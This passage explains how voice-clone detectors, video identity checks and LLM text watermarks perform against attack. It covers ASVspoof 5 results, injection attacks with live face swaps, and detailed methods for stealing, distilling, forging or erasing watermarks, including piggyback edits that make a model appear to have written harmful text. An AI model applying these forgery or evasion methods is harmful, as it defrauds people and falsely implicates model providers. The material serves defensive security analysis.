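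One of the leading ASVspoof 5 entries did that. Another raised the countermeasure's score to the power of 1,000 and multiplied it by the verifier's score. On a scale from 0 to 1, a countermeasure score of 0.999 becomes 0.37 and one of 0.99 becomes 0.00004, so even slight doubt about a recording is enough to reject it, whatever the verifier's score. The two entries performed almost equally well.

### The ASVspoof 5 recordings

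Earlier ASVspoof competitions, which began in 2015, mainly used studio recordings of about 100 people. For the fifth, the organisers used audiobooks that almost 2,000 volunteers had recorded, mostly at home with their own equipment. The test set for countermeasures contains 138,688 genuine recordings and 542,086 fakes. None of its speakers appear in the training data.

Some of the fakes came from text-to-speech programs, which read text aloud in the victim's voice. Others came from voice conversion, which makes one person's recorded speech sound like another's. The training set contains eight attacks, the development set that teams used to check their progress contains eight others, and the evaluation set contains 16 more, so a detector could not succeed just by memorising the training attacks. However, at least seven of the 16 evaluation attacks reuse or modify an attack from the development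 set.

The specialists who made the later attacks could test their clones on substitute verifiers and countermeasures and adjust their programs based on the results. Seven of the 16 attacks are also adversarial, meaning that a filter alters the finished fake to mislead a detector. One filter, Malafide, targets countermeasures, and another, Malacopula, targets verifiers.

In some older collections, detectors could tell real recordings from fake ones by accidental differences unrelated to speech synthesis. The organisers therefore reduced differences in peak volume, overall length and the silence at each end.

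Teams could enter under two conditions. In the closed condition, they could train countermeasures only on the competition's own training data. In the open condition, they could also use foundation models, large networks that had learned general features of speech from huge collections of recordings, as long as those recordings did not overlap with the evaluation data. Wang and colleagues kept the conditions separate because entries built on different amounts of speech are hard to compare fairly. They included the open condition because both attackers and defenders are likely to use such models in practice.

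### Costs and results

The weighted sum of error rates that the organisers used to rank countermeasures is called the detection cost function (DCF):

DCF = β · P(miss) + P(false alarm)

Here a miss means rejecting genuine speech and a false alarm means accepting a fake, the reverse of the usual sense, in which a false alarm flags something genuine. The organisers assumed that accepting a fake costs ten times as much as rejecting a genuine recording, and that 5% of recordings are fake. This gives

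β = (1/10) · (0.95/0.05) = 1.90

The rate of rejecting genuine speech gets the greater weight because genuine recordings are 19 times as common as spoofed ones. Accepting every recording gives a cost of 1, so a countermeasure is useful only if its cost is lower.

The table shows the organisers' two baselines and four of the best entries. The second column uses the threshold that worked best on the evaluation set, and the third uses one fixed in advance.

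| Countermeasure | Cost at best threshold | Cost at fixed threshold | EER |
|---|---|---|---|
| RawNet2, baseline | 0.827 | 0.992 | 36.0% |
| AASIST, baseline | 0.711 | 0.930 | 29.1% |
| T32, first in closed condition | 0.244 | 0.996 | 8.6% |
| T24, third in closed condition | 0.298 | 0.298 | 10.4% |
| T45, first in open condition | 0.075 | 1.000 | 2.6% |
| T27, third in open condition | 0.094 | 0.138 | 3.4% |

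Both baselines had done well on earlier ASVspoof data. In the closed condition, 27 of the 31 competing entries beat the better baseline, but some had trouble with unfamiliar attacks. *ASASVIcomtech* (2024) reports that one team's closed entry had an EER of 18.6% on the preliminary test and 28.4% on the full evaluation set. The team's open entry had an EER of 5.0%.

A separate track tested verifiers and countermeasures together. Its cost also counts cases where the system accepts a genuine recording of the wrong person, and again equals 1 for a system that accepts everyone. The organisers' verifier alone had a cost of 0.687. Adding the AASIST countermeasure lowered this only to 0.681, so adding a detector helps little if it cannot recognise the fakes being used. The best closed entry reached 0.281 and the best open entry 0.076. The top three teams in each condition combined one or two verifiers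 with three to 12 countermeasures.

### Adversarial filters and neural compression

In the closed condition, applying the Malafide filter to a text-to-speech attack made it substantially harder for countermeasures to detect. Malacopula weakened them less, and the best closed entry did better against two attacks that used it. In the combined track, where Malacopula could also mislead the verifier, it raised the median detection cost among the better half of closed entries by more than 0.1. Using foundation models greatly reduced the difference between adversarial and ordinary attacks, but adversarial attacks generally remained harder to detect.

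In the closed condition, the hardest attack to detect was MaryTTS, one of the oldest, which builds sentences from pieces of recorded speech. Two much newer cloning programs were the easiest. This may be because all eight training attacks generated speech with neural networks, so closed detectors had learned nothing about the joins between real recordings. In the open condition, MaryTTS was among the easiest attacks to detect, and the hardest was YourTTS, a freely available cloning program, with a cost of 0.33.

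Compression also made detection harder. The organisers passed some genuine and fake recordings through Encodec, a codec that uses a neural network to compress speech and rebuild it. On these recordings, the best entry in the closed condition had a cost of 0.35, and the next best 0.55. In the open condition, the median cost among the better half of entries was 0.26 with Encodec and less than 0.2 with other kinds of compression.

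Wang and colleagues point out that neural codecs can leave traces in genuine speech similar to those left by cloning programs. If telephone and messaging services adopt these codecs, genuine callers' speech could contain the traces that countermeasures use to detect cloned voices. Software that removes background noise may have the same effect.

### Setting the threshold in advance

A bank cannot choose its threshold in hindsight. If s is the log-likelihood ratio of genuine to fake speech, the expected cost is lowest when the system accepts every recording with

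s > −log β ≈ −0.64

The best entry in the open condition, T45, produced scores between 0 and 1 instead. These were all above the threshold of −0.64, so T45 accepted every fake, even though it had the lowest EER in the competition. Thirteen of the other 33 open entries also accepted every fake at this threshold.

T45 could separate real speech from fakes, but its scores were on the wrong scale. When Wang and colleagues converted each score y to log(y/(1 − y)), its decisions became much better. Much of the gap in the table is therefore easy to close. The organisers had encouraged teams to submit log-likelihood ratios but did not require it. T27 had already adjusted its scores in this way, but its cost was still 47% higher at the fixed threshold than at the best one.

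The right threshold also depends on how common fakes are. If one call in 1,000 were fake and the costs stayed the same, β would rise from 1.9 to about 100. A countermeasure set to T45's EER of 2.6% would then have a cost of 2.6, worse than accepting every caller. The bank would have to set a more lenient threshold and miss more clones.

### Speech from other sources

A threshold that suits one set of recordings may not suit another, and the detectors themselves do worse on unfamiliar speech. After the competition, four of the five best open teams ran their countermeasures on samples from other collections. Their EERs were 3.3% to 4.3% on ASVspoof 5 recordings but 10% to 27% on those from earlier ASVspoof competitions. On internet recordings of celebrities and politicians, the EERs were 6.9% to 14.7%.

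Even these figures are optimistic, because the EER uses a separate threshold for each collection. At any single threshold, at least one of the two error rates equals or exceeds the EER.

More varied training data helped only somewhat. Wang and colleagues trained another detector on different combinations of ASVspoof data and tested it on 14 collections. The best combination had an average EER of 11%. On Codecfake, a collection of fakes made with neural codecs, every combination had an EER of at least 21.7%.

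The detector that does best on the development set also may not do best against new attacks. *Unmasking Deepfakes* (2025) compared detectors trained on recordings with different kinds of added distortion. One had an EER of 0.34% on the development set and 4.75% on the evaluation set. Another did worse on the development set, at 1.82%, but better on the evaluation set, at 4.17%.

All the genuine speech in ASVspoof 5 is English read aloud from books. Bank customers on the phone speak spontaneously, perhaps in another language, so error rates at a bank could differ.

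### Voice identification after a successful clone

Joseph Cox of Motherboard used a clone of his own voice to get into his Lloyds Bank account by telephone, according to IT Brew's *Voice generation AI blows through bank’s voice ID security* (2023). He made the clone from about five minutes of speech, and the bank's system accepted it after several attempts and some adjustments. He also needed his date of birth, which is not hard for a criminal to find. Lloyds kept the service, describing it as optional and more secure than traditional methods based on what a customer knows.

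A Guardian Australia journalist ran a similar test on Centrelink, the Australian benefits service, an incident the AI Incident Database dates to March 2023. Slashdot's *AI Fools Voice Recognition Used To Verify Identity By Australian Tax Office* reproduces part of the newspaper's report. The journalist needed four minutes of audio and a customer reference number, which appears in letters from Centrelink and other organisations. Callers could use the telephone service to get information about benefit payments and order replacement concession or healthcare cards.

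Services Australia, which runs Centrelink, declined to tell the newspaper whether it would change or remove the system. The agency's spokesman, Hank Jongen, called voice recognition "highly secure" in YourLifeChoices' *Major security threat in government voice recognition* and said staff apply additional tests in unusual circumstances. According to Biometric Update's *AI tools make layering technologies a requirement for voice authentication*, the agency claimed on its website that the system already included liveness detection, which is supposed to check that a live person is speaking.

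The Australian Taxation Office (ATO) also uses voice identification. Its *Privacy notice* (2026), published in January, describes how callers can still enrol a voiceprint or use one to verify their identity. The notice does not show whether the ATO has improved its detection of clones since 2023.

Both reporters had their own personal details and plenty of clear recordings, and one success each is too little to estimate how often a clone would pass. But an attacker may be able to call more than once. If a clone had a 10% chance on each call and the calls were independent, the chance of at least one success in five calls would be 41%. Security therefore depends on the limit on failed attempts as well as the error rate for a single call.

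*Deepfakes in the Financial Sector*, from the financial industry security body FS-ISAC, warns that voice authentication without additional measures lets fraudsters combine voice samples with stolen personal data to move money. Banks are responding by adding deepfake detection and by asking for a PIN or the answer to a security question as well as the voice, according to American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better*. A PIN helps because an attacker cannot work it out from a recording of the customer's voice.

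## Fake faces in online identity checks

A company that signs up a new customer online may have nothing on file about them, so it asks for an identity document and a live video of their face. Software that swaps faces in real time now lets one person go through this check looking like another.

### Document, face match and liveness

A typical check has three steps. The customer first shows an identity document to the camera, and software or a member of staff looks for signs of forgery, such as a hologram that doesn't shimmer when the card moves. A face-matching program then compares the photo on the document with the face in the video, usually by their embeddings, as a speaker verifier does with voices. The last step, liveness detection, tests whether a real person is in front of the camera at that moment, since a printed photo of the victim might otherwise be enough. Many systems ask the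 customer to turn their head. Others look for signs of life without asking the customer to do anything, for example by detecting a pulse, although a face swap can preserve the impostor's pulse.

The applicant supplies both faces that the program compares. If someone forges a document with a photo and shows the same face in a fake video, a perfect match proves only that the two forgeries show the same face. To catch the fraud, the company has to spot that either the document or the video is fake.

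Laboratories that test these systems report two main error rates. The impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) is the share of attacks that the system accepts. The false reject rate (FRR) is the share of genuine users that it rejects. If the system were treated as a detector of attacks, its true positive rate would be 1 minus the IAPAR, and its false positive rate would be the FRR. Laboratories also measure the false accept rate (FAR), the share of people the system accepts when they claim to be someone else but don't try to look like them.

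### In front of the camera and behind it

In a presentation attack, the attacker shows the camera something false, such as a printed photo, a mask or a screen playing a deepfake. In an injection attack, the attacker replaces the camera's video with other video, so the false face never appears in front of a lens. Software that looks for the edge of a mask or the glare of a screen will find neither in an injected video.

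Chris Allgrove, co-founder of the testing laboratory Ingenium Biometrics, described three places where injection can happen: the camera feed, the app or device that processes the video, and the connection between the app and the remote service that makes the decision. Biometric Update's *FIDO testing experts address deepfake threat and biometrics certification changes* (2026) reports that he also sorted the methods into six groups. Four use a false or modified capture device: virtual cameras in software, virtual cameras in hardware, external video capture cards, and emulators, which are programs that imitate a phone. The other two replace genuine video after the device has captured it, either inside the app or on the way to the server. The methods vary widely in effectiveness, and Allgrove said that emulators mostly fail against systems designed to detect injection.

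Suppliers disagree about which of these places they are responsible for protecting. According to Allgrove, some consider the video outside their responsibility once the app has processed it. A customer who buys a well-tested liveness check may therefore still have an unprotected connection behind it.

### The test of Google's selfie video

On 23 July 2026, Google introduced a way for people to recover their accounts with a short video of their face. The account holder first records a reference video while following instructions to move their head. If they later have trouble signing in, they record another, and Google compares the two. Gronberg and Forszt (2026) wrote in *Introducing selfie for sign-in* that Google has several layers of protection against fake photos and videos, including the face match, the head movements and its usual checks for suspicious sign-ins.

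Soon afterwards, the security company Reality Defender tested the enrolment step using its own account, and the trade press reported the result in August. *Red-teaming Google’s new selfie video sign-in proves liveness is not enough* (Khambholia, 2026) describes how an employee followed Google's instructions at a Windows laptop while commercial face-swap software gave them another person's face. The browser received the altered video as if it came from the camera. The team did not build a deepfake model or exploit a flaw in Google's systems. Google accepted the false face in both enrolment attempts.

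The head movements were no obstacle because a real person was making them. Khambholia separates whether someone is responding in real time from whether the video shows that person's actual face. Guided movements test the first, and a live face swap passes because someone really is responding.

Two successes in two attempts say little about how often the attack works. If its true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of two successes is p². The lowest rate that is compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that would produce it 5% of the time:

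p² = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.22

The test therefore supports only the claim that the success rate is above about 22%. Ten successes in ten attempts would have raised this lower limit to 74%. Both attempts used the same company account and the same kind of laptop, browser and software, so the 22% figure applies only to those conditions. Khambholia likewise says the result does not establish a general success rate.

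The test also did not show that anyone can take over an account. Google's *Take, manage & use a selfie video* explains that users cannot add a selfie video while locked out, so an attacker would first have to get in some other way. Google does not describe any face comparison at enrolment, when there is no earlier video to compare with. An intruder who was already signed in might therefore be able to enrol their own face, and would need a face swap mainly to stay anonymous.

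The more serious attack would be to get into a locked account by imitating its owner. The false face would have to match the saved video, and the attempt would have to pass Google's other checks. Reality Defender did not test this attack, or whether someone else could later use the false face it had enrolled. ID Tech's *Reality Defender Enrolls Synthetic Face in Google Selfie Sign-In Test* concludes that the result is evidence of a weakness in enrolment under the conditions tested.

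Reality Defender sells deepfake detection, and Khambholia's article recommends adding it to identity checks. The company therefore had more reason to publish a success than a failure, though the result may still be correct. Nobody appears to have repeated the test independently, and Google does not seem to have responded publicly. Biometric Update's *Reality Defender red team enrolls fake faces in Google’s biometric account protection* compares the result only with Google's launch announcement, which came before the test.

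### A fraud that a glitch exposed

In August 2026, Spanish police announced the arrest of a man in Murcia whom they accuse of using AI face-mask software for fraud. According to Europa Press' *Detenido al fallar la máscara facial de IA que utilizaba para obtener certificados de firma electrónica*, he tried 38 times to pass video identity checks as more than 30 real people. The company that ran the checks issues digital signature certificates, which he allegedly meant to use for further fraud.

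Police say he appeared in the video calls with forged identity cards while software changed his face to match the photo on each card. He allegedly used coloured household lights to imitate the glint of the cards' security features. The scheme combined a presentation attack against the document check with a live face swap against the face match and the liveness check.

Fooling the identity check for a digital certificate matters because anyone who verifies a signature uses the certificate to identify whose key made it. An impostor who obtains a certificate in a victim's name holds the private key, so every signature made with it is mathematically valid, and cryptography cannot correct the failed identity check.

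The face-swap software eventually lagged for about a second, and the certificate company's security staff saw the man's real face. The glitch identified him, but the inquiry had already begun because of a series of suspicious requests, which the company had flagged, according to Help Net Security's *Split-second deepfake glitch blows digital certificate fraudster’s cover* (2026). Investigators then traced his messages and payments to more than 320 phone lines on 24 devices. Most of the lines were registered under stolen identities.

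Police have not said how many of the 38 attempts succeeded, so the case does not show how well the company's check works. Europa Press writes that he managed to impersonate multiple victims, which suggests that some attempts succeeded.

It is also weak evidence of how common such fraud is, because people who make many attempts are much more likely to be found. Suppose, for illustration, that each call has an independent 1 in 38 chance of exposing the attacker through a visible glitch. Someone who made 38 calls would have a 64% chance of being exposed, but someone who made three would have only an 8% chance. A person who makes few attempts also leaves a shorter trail of repeated contact details and payments. Known cases will therefore tend to involve persistent attackers or faulty software, while a careful attacker who succeeds the first time may never appear in the figures. Better software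 would make glitches rarer, so discovered cases could fall while successful frauds rose.

Surveys of victims can also miss deepfakes. Biometric Update's *AI fraud pushes identity defenses toward IAD and continuous verification* (2026) cites a survey in which 12% of US fraud victims in 2025 had noticed that a deepfake or other AI was used. According to the survey, the true figure may be higher, since victims do not always realise what deceived them. If an impostor uses someone's identity to obtain a certificate over a video call, that person may not even know the call took place.

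### Unpredictable challenges

One defense against fake faces is challenge and response, in which the system sends an unpredictable request that the attacker cannot prepare for and accepts only the right answer, given at the right time. For video calls, researchers at New York University are developing challenges that resemble CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs. One of the researchers, Govind Mittal, warns in NYU Tandon's *Real-time video Deepfake scams are here. This tool attempts to zap them* that ten pictures from someone's Instagram account can now be enough to imitate them.

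Asking a customer to turn their head is a weak challenge against a live face swap, even if the movements are requested in random order, because the operator can make them and the software will reproduce them on the fake face. A better challenge requires something the operator can't supply by moving. Stephanie Schuckers, a professor at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, described one that uses reflections in the eye. The customer's screen shows shapes in random order, and the system checks that the camera records their reflections in the same order.

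With four possible shapes and five rounds, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 sequences, so a video recorded earlier would have about one chance in a thousand of containing the right one. Randomness gives less protection against software that works in real time, because the attacker can see the shapes on the screen and doesn't have to guess them. The software still has to draw a convincing reflection at the right place on a moving eye, without a noticeable delay. Schuckers says that this "really raises the bar" for attackers and is one of several methods that appear to be effective.

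The operator of face-swap software is also looking at a screen, so the operator's real eyes reflect the same shapes. Whether those reflections survive the swap depends largely on how the software handles the eyes. A swap that redraws the eyes from scratch may lose the reflections, but one that follows the original frames closely might keep them, as it can keep the visible signs of a pulse. A developer would need to test the challenge on many face-swap programs because they differ widely. In Schuckers's laboratory, one app produced a face that matched the target person in every frame, while another produced a face that looked convincing at a glance but matched in none.

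Schuckers also found that most of the fakes in the standard datasets for training detectors did not match the person they were supposed to imitate, so they would have failed the face match anyway. A detector's success on them is poor evidence that it can catch the more dangerous fakes, which match well enough to reach the liveness check.

### Checks on the capture device

The other defense is to check where the video came from. Khambholia recommends looking for virtual cameras and other signs of injection, and checking that nobody has tampered with the device or the app. These checks do not depend on how realistic the face is, so they can stop a perfect fake. But each check covers only part of the video's route. For example, confirming that a phone has a real camera does not help if an attacker replaces the video after the camera records it.

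The device also affects how much a service can check. Google lets people enrol a selfie video for sign-in on a computer with a camera, as Reality Defender did in its test, but it requires a phone or tablet when the video is used to prove that a person and not a bot is operating an account. Computers generally give their owners more control over what counts as a camera, so a service that accepts them can be less sure where the video came from. Refusing computers would shut out people who have no suitable phone.

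An attacker who cannot inject video can still play a deepfake on a screen and point a real camera at it. This is a presentation attack, and the identity check may detect it by recognising the screen. Identity checks therefore need defences against both injection and presentation attacks, and a buyer can learn little about one defence from a test of the other.

### Certificates and laboratory results

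The FIDO Alliance, an industry association that sets sign-in standards, certifies face-verification products that pass tests at an accredited laboratory. Biometric Update's *FIDO Alliance launches comprehensive selfie biometric IDV certification program* reports that each certificate rests on at least 10,000 test verifications. The tests cover attacks, genuine users, ordinary impostors, and the match between a selfie and an identity document. The revision history in FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements v4.1* (2025) shows that the alliance added deepfake video to its presentation attacks in 2023.

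The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Certified Products* lists Ingenium's test results for Dynamic Liveness, a product of the British company iProov. The system accepted 0.00% of attacks and 0.021% of ordinary impostors, and rejected 0.14% of genuine users. The Paypers' *iProov's Dynamic Liveness solution earns FIDO Certification* reports more than 10,000 tests with no successful attack.

How reassuring the zero is depends on the number of attacks, which is only part of the 10,000. If a system stops all of n independent attacks, the highest success rate compatible with this at 95% confidence is

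p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If 100 attacks in a test all fail, the result rules out, with 95% confidence, only success rates above about 3%. Ruling out rates above 1% takes 299 attacks without a success, and ruling out rates above 0.3% takes about 1,000. Even with a 1% success rate, someone who made 38 attempts, as the man in Murcia allegedly did, would have a 32% chance of succeeding at least once if the attempts were independent.

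These limits hold only for the masks and deepfake programs the laboratory used, and a new program could do much better.

FIDO's tests may also leave out the kind of attack that Reality Defender used. FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements v4.0.1* (2024) has a clause on injection attacks that applies only to remote face checks. However, the technology site Notebookcheck says that FIDO and the other usual certification schemes test attacks in front of the camera but not injection attacks. iProov also separates the two, citing its FIDO certificate as evidence about presentation attacks, including deepfakes shown to the camera, and a European specification, CEN/TS 18099, for injection attacks.

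The latest version of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines*, which US federal agencies follow, requires the detection of injection attacks. Biometric Update's *iProov certified for biometric deepfake protection with Ingenium IAD test* reports that Ingenium completed an injection test of iProov's product in September 2025, and that iProov claims to be the first supplier independently confirmed to meet the new requirements.

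According to iProov (2026), the system turned away 1.3% of genuine users in its evaluation under the European specification. The limit is a generous 15%, so a product could reject one genuine customer in seven and still comply. The rejection rate was about nine times the 0.14% in the FIDO test, though the two tests may have differed in their participants and settings. The rate also doesn't show how many injected videos the laboratory tried, which a buyer would need to know to judge a claim that none got through.

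Schuckers said version 5.0 of FIDO's requirements brings face verification closer to NIST's guidelines, with more test subjects at the second certification level and stricter limits on false accepts and false rejects. More subjects will make estimates of the error rates for ordinary users more precise, but will not by themselves add new kinds of attack to the tests. FIDO certifies document checks separately, so a service may need one certificate for its document check and another for face verification, as well as a test for injection.

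According to Notebookcheck, NIST requires a second factor alongside any biometric check, such as a face scan, and an alternative for people who cannot or do not want to use one. Notebookcheck still considers Google's selfie video useful as one of several ways to recover an account, and safer than a code sent by text message, which a criminal can intercept by taking over the victim's phone number.

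## Forged watermarks in text

The developer of a language model can plant a watermark in each text as the model writes it, whereas an identity check has to work with whatever the camera records. The watermark is a pattern that depends on a secret key, so the developer can calculate how often it would appear in human writing by chance.

Several companies began introducing text watermarks in 2026 because the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark generated text in a machine-readable way. Future Claude models will watermark their text everywhere, not only in the EU, according to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026). OpenAI will at first add watermarks only for users in the EU, though customers elsewhere who build on its models can opt in, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI is adding invisible watermarks to ChatGPT and Codex*. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*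 describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations.

A forged watermark could make a student's own essay look machine-written, or embarrass a company whose model appears to have written something abusive.

### The green list

The best-known design comes from Kirchenbauer and colleagues' *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). A language model scores each candidate for the next token (a word or piece of a word) and converts the scores into probabilities. The watermark alters these scores. A function combines the secret key with one or more preceding tokens to produce a random-looking number, which determines how the vocabulary is split into "green" tokens, which make up a fixed share γ, and "red" ones. The program adds a constant δ to the score of every green token, and the model then picks a token as usual. A word that is green after "the" may be red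 after "a", so a reader doesn't see the same words favoured throughout the text.

A typical δ of 2 multiplies the odds of a green token by e², or about 7.4. If the chance of a green token would otherwise have been 25%, it rises to 71%. But if a particular red token had a 99% probability, the chance of a green one rises only from 1% to 7%. Passages with few likely next tokens, such as exact facts and computer code, therefore carry little of the watermark.

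The detector needs the key but not the model. It works out the green list for each position in the text, counts the green tokens and calculates

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here G is the number of green tokens, T is the total number of tokens and γ is the share of the vocabulary that is green. γT is the number of green tokens expected by chance, and the square root is the standard deviation of the green token count in unmarked text. The score z measures how many standard deviations G lies above γT.

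With a γ of 0.25, an unmarked text of 200 tokens would contain an average of 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 6.1. A score of 4, which unmarked text would reach roughly once in 30,000 times, requires 75 green tokens. A forger therefore only has to raise the green share from 25% to 37.5%, and most of the tokens can still be red. Choosing green tokens 50% of the time in half of the text, and at the chance rate in the rest, is enough to reach that share. In a text of 800 tokens, a green share of about 31% is enough.

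### Learning the rules from a model's answers

Sadasivan and colleagues, who proved the limit on detecting unmarked text, had also shown that a person could write a forgery by hand after studying which words a small watermarked model favoured. Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024) automated the attack in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*. They assumed an attacker who knows the watermark's design but not its key, can query the watermarked model through its public interface, and has a second language model to write with. The attacker doesn't need access to the detector.

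The attacker collects the model's answers and counts how often each token follows each context, meaning the tokens just before it. Let w be the token's share of occurrences after a given context in watermarked text, and b its share in ordinary text, which can come from the attacker's own model. The token's score for that context is

s = ½ · min(w/b, 2) if w ≥ b, and 0 otherwise

A token that appears at least twice as often as normal gets the top score, s = 1. The attacker can forge the watermark without recovering the key by adding a multiple of s to the second model's token scores, much as the real watermark adds δ to the scores of green tokens.

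Most contexts appear too rarely in the collected answers to give reliable counts. With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, there are a trillion possible sequences of three. Jovanović and colleagues mainly attacked a variant called SelfHash, which uses the candidate token and the three before it. SelfHash assigns each of these four tokens a number, and its choice of green tokens depends only on the candidate and whichever token has the lowest number. The same rule therefore applies whenever that token is nearby. The attacker can guess which of the preceding tokens matters and combine evidence from many contexts that contain it. When the attack didn't combine evidence this way, its success rate fell from around 80% to below 50%.

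Jovanović and colleagues collected 30,000 answers, which would have cost $42 at ChatGPT's prices at the time. They counted a forgery as successful only if GPT-4 also rated its quality as adequate. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, 82% of the forgeries succeeded on ordinary writing tasks and 83% on harmful requests. The watermarked model had refused all the harmful requests, but the attacker's own model refused only 4% of them, so the watermarked model's owner could be blamed for text that the model had refused to write. Tightening the false positive rate to one in a million barely lowered the success rate, because most forgeries scored well above the threshold.

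About 10,000 answers would have worked as well as 30,000, and even 1,000 gave a success rate of around 40%. *Beyond A Fixed Seal* (2026) reports that a later method matched an earlier stealing attack with 2,000 watermarked texts instead of 10,000.

An attacker can also use the stolen rules to remove watermarks, by steering a paraphraser away from green tokens instead of towards them. On long texts, a paraphraser removed the SelfHash watermark about 1% of the time without the stolen rules and about 85% of the time with them.

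### Training a model on watermarked text

An attacker can also skip the counting and train a model on watermarked text until its output carries the watermark. This is a form of distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. The model learns the preference for green tokens along with the text's other patterns, so the attacker doesn't need to know how the watermark works. *DITTO* (2026), presented at the computational linguistics conference EACL, uses distillation this way to make one model's text appear to come from another.

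*RLSpoofer* (2026) reports an attack that needs far less material, starting from only 100 pairs of a human text and a watermarked paraphrase of it. The attack uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for output that achieves a goal, and needs no access to the detector. Across five attacking models and six watermarks, the paper reports strong results both for watermarks that change word probabilities and for those that do not.

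The watermark in Claude belongs to the latter kind. It is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. A language model normally settles the choice between likely words with a random number, and here the key and the preceding words supply that number. The simplest watermark of this kind, called Gumbel-max, gives each candidate token v a number r(v) between 0 and 1 and chooses the token with the largest value of

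r(v)^(1/p(v))

where p(v) is the token's ordinary probability. Averaged over all possible keys, every token still comes up as often as it would have without the watermark. But the chosen tokens tend to have high values of r, and the detector, which can recompute r from the key, adds up −log(1 − r) over the text. Unmarked text scores about 1 per token and watermarked text scores more. A forger would have to learn which tokens have high values in which contexts, much as with a green list.

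In *Know the Design, Pick the Attack*, Carmona, Irureta and colleagues (2026) tested how well several watermark designs resist forgery by counting, by Jovanović and colleagues' method and by distillation on 10,000 watermarked texts. They also tried to erase each watermark by paraphrasing and other edits. The table gives the best result of any attack, in percent, for text from two models, OPT-1.3B and Mistral-7B. The false positive rate was 5%, so a forgery rate near 5% is no better than chance. The last column shows what share of the detector's advantage over guessing, measured by AUROC, the edits destroyed.

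| Watermark | What selects the favoured tokens | Forged (OPT / Mistral) | Erased (OPT / Mistral) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram | Key alone | 100 / 100 | 15 / 18 |
| KGW-1, green list | One preceding token | 94 / 90 | 37 / 41 |
| SIR | Meaning of the preceding text | 87 / 94 | 25 / 22 |
| KGW-4, green list | Several preceding tokens | 5 / 7 | 93 / 80 |
| SynthID-Text | Several preceding tokens | 6 / 9 | 66 / 68 |
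| KeyedLex | Grammar of the previous sentence | 33 / 56 | 53 / 60 |

A rule that depends on one preceding token recurs constantly, so a thief can learn it. Making the rule depend on several tokens makes it harder to learn because it seldom recurs, but changing any one of those tokens then changes the rule, so paraphrasing destroys the watermark. Carmona and colleagues designed KeyedLex to use only four lists and switch between them once per sentence. Its detector tries all four on every sentence, so an edit that would point it to the wrong list doesn't erase the watermark by itself.

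The low forgery rate for SynthID-Text holds only for the attacks in this test, which did not include RLSpoofer. Carmona and colleagues also used the published version, because the versions Anthropic and OpenAI use are not public. The removal figures for the easily forged watermarks may be too low, since none of the editing attacks used stolen rules as Jovanović and colleagues had.

### Changing the meaning of a genuine text

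In the easiest forgery, the attacker asks the watermarked model for a harmless text and changes a few words to make it false or harmful, for example by deleting "not" from a safety warning or by putting a real person's name into an account of a crime. The attacker doesn't have to steal the watermark's rules or train a model. Researchers call this a piggyback attack because the altered text still carries the genuine watermark.

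Suppose a text of 200 tokens contains 90 green ones, which gives a z of 6.5. If the attacker's edits reduce the green count by five, z falls to 5.7, still far above a threshold of 4. If they reduce it by 15, to 75, z is still just above the threshold.

That allows many more than 15 edits. If the green list depends on the one preceding token, changing a token also changes the list for the next, so each isolated edit affects two tokens. If the attacker chooses the edits without regard to colour, the chance that each affected token is green falls from 45% to 25%, so each edit removes 0.4 green tokens on average. The attacker could therefore change about 37 of the 200 tokens. If the list depends on the three preceding tokens, each edit affects four tokens, and the attacker could change about 18.

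Measurements suggest similar tolerance. In *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026), Milis, Sander and colleagues at Meta and the University of Maryland replaced a random 10% of the tokens in watermarked texts averaging 360 tokens. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector missed only 8.6% of the altered texts with a green-list watermark and 1.5% of those with Gumbel-max. Each text it still detected was a failed removal, but would be a success for a piggyback forger, who needs the watermark to survive editing.

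OpenAI's watermark, textGrain, tolerates less editing. Digital Trends reports that replacing 10% of words with synonyms cut detection from about 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% cut it to 17%. But changing a single word, or 0.25% of the total, may be enough to reverse the meaning of a 400-word text. Anthropic also expects that light editing probably won't completely remove Claude's watermark.

Developers want this tolerance because otherwise anyone could remove a watermark by correcting a few words. But the detector only counts tokens, so it cannot tell a harmless correction from one that reverses the meaning. A digital signature on the exact text would expose any change, but changing a single comma would invalidate it. Some researchers have built cryptographic signatures into the wording. According to Milis and colleagues, these methods either tolerate edits poorly, because the detector needs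 an unbroken stretch of the original, or are impractical for text that leaves the model few choices.

A company's claims about its watermark therefore matter as much as the threshold. Anthropic says that a watermark can show only that Claude was probably involved at some point, and can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. By that standard, a detector that flags a piggyback forgery is correct, because the model did write most of the words. People go wrong when they take the watermark as proof that the model wrote the harmful sentence.

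### What the attacker can see

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MarkSec*, compared attacks on watermarks by the access each one needs. Five of the methods involve stealing information about the watermark's rules. They tested whether two of those could forge four versions of the green-list watermark, with 100 forged texts for each.

DE-MARK sends the model specially chosen prompts and reads the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens. The detector accepted 98% to 100% of its forgeries. When an AI grader also had to find the text acceptable, the success rate fell to between 47% and 64%, depending on the version. Jovanović and colleagues' method uses only finished texts. The detector accepted at most 1% of its forgeries, and none of those met the quality requirement.

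An attack should be easier if the attacker can see the model's token probabilities. If a watermark raises a token's probability from 5% to 14%, such an attacker may notice after a few prompts. Someone with only finished texts has to count many occurrences of the token in the same context. A company can withhold the probabilities by returning only the finished text.

But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of access, because the two attacks differ in other ways. It also conflicts with earlier and later results for the same method. Jovanović and colleagues forged more than 80% of texts without seeing any probabilities, and Carmona and colleagues used the method to forge 90% to 94% when the green list depended on one preceding token. A stricter threshold cannot explain the failure in MarkSec, because Li and colleagues aimed for a false positive rate of 1%, ten times the rate Jovanović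 and colleagues had used. The models, the collected texts and the settings also differed, and Li and colleagues do not say which of these was responsible. Their result shows that the attack can fail completely in one set-up, but it does not establish that attackers who see only finished texts are harmless.

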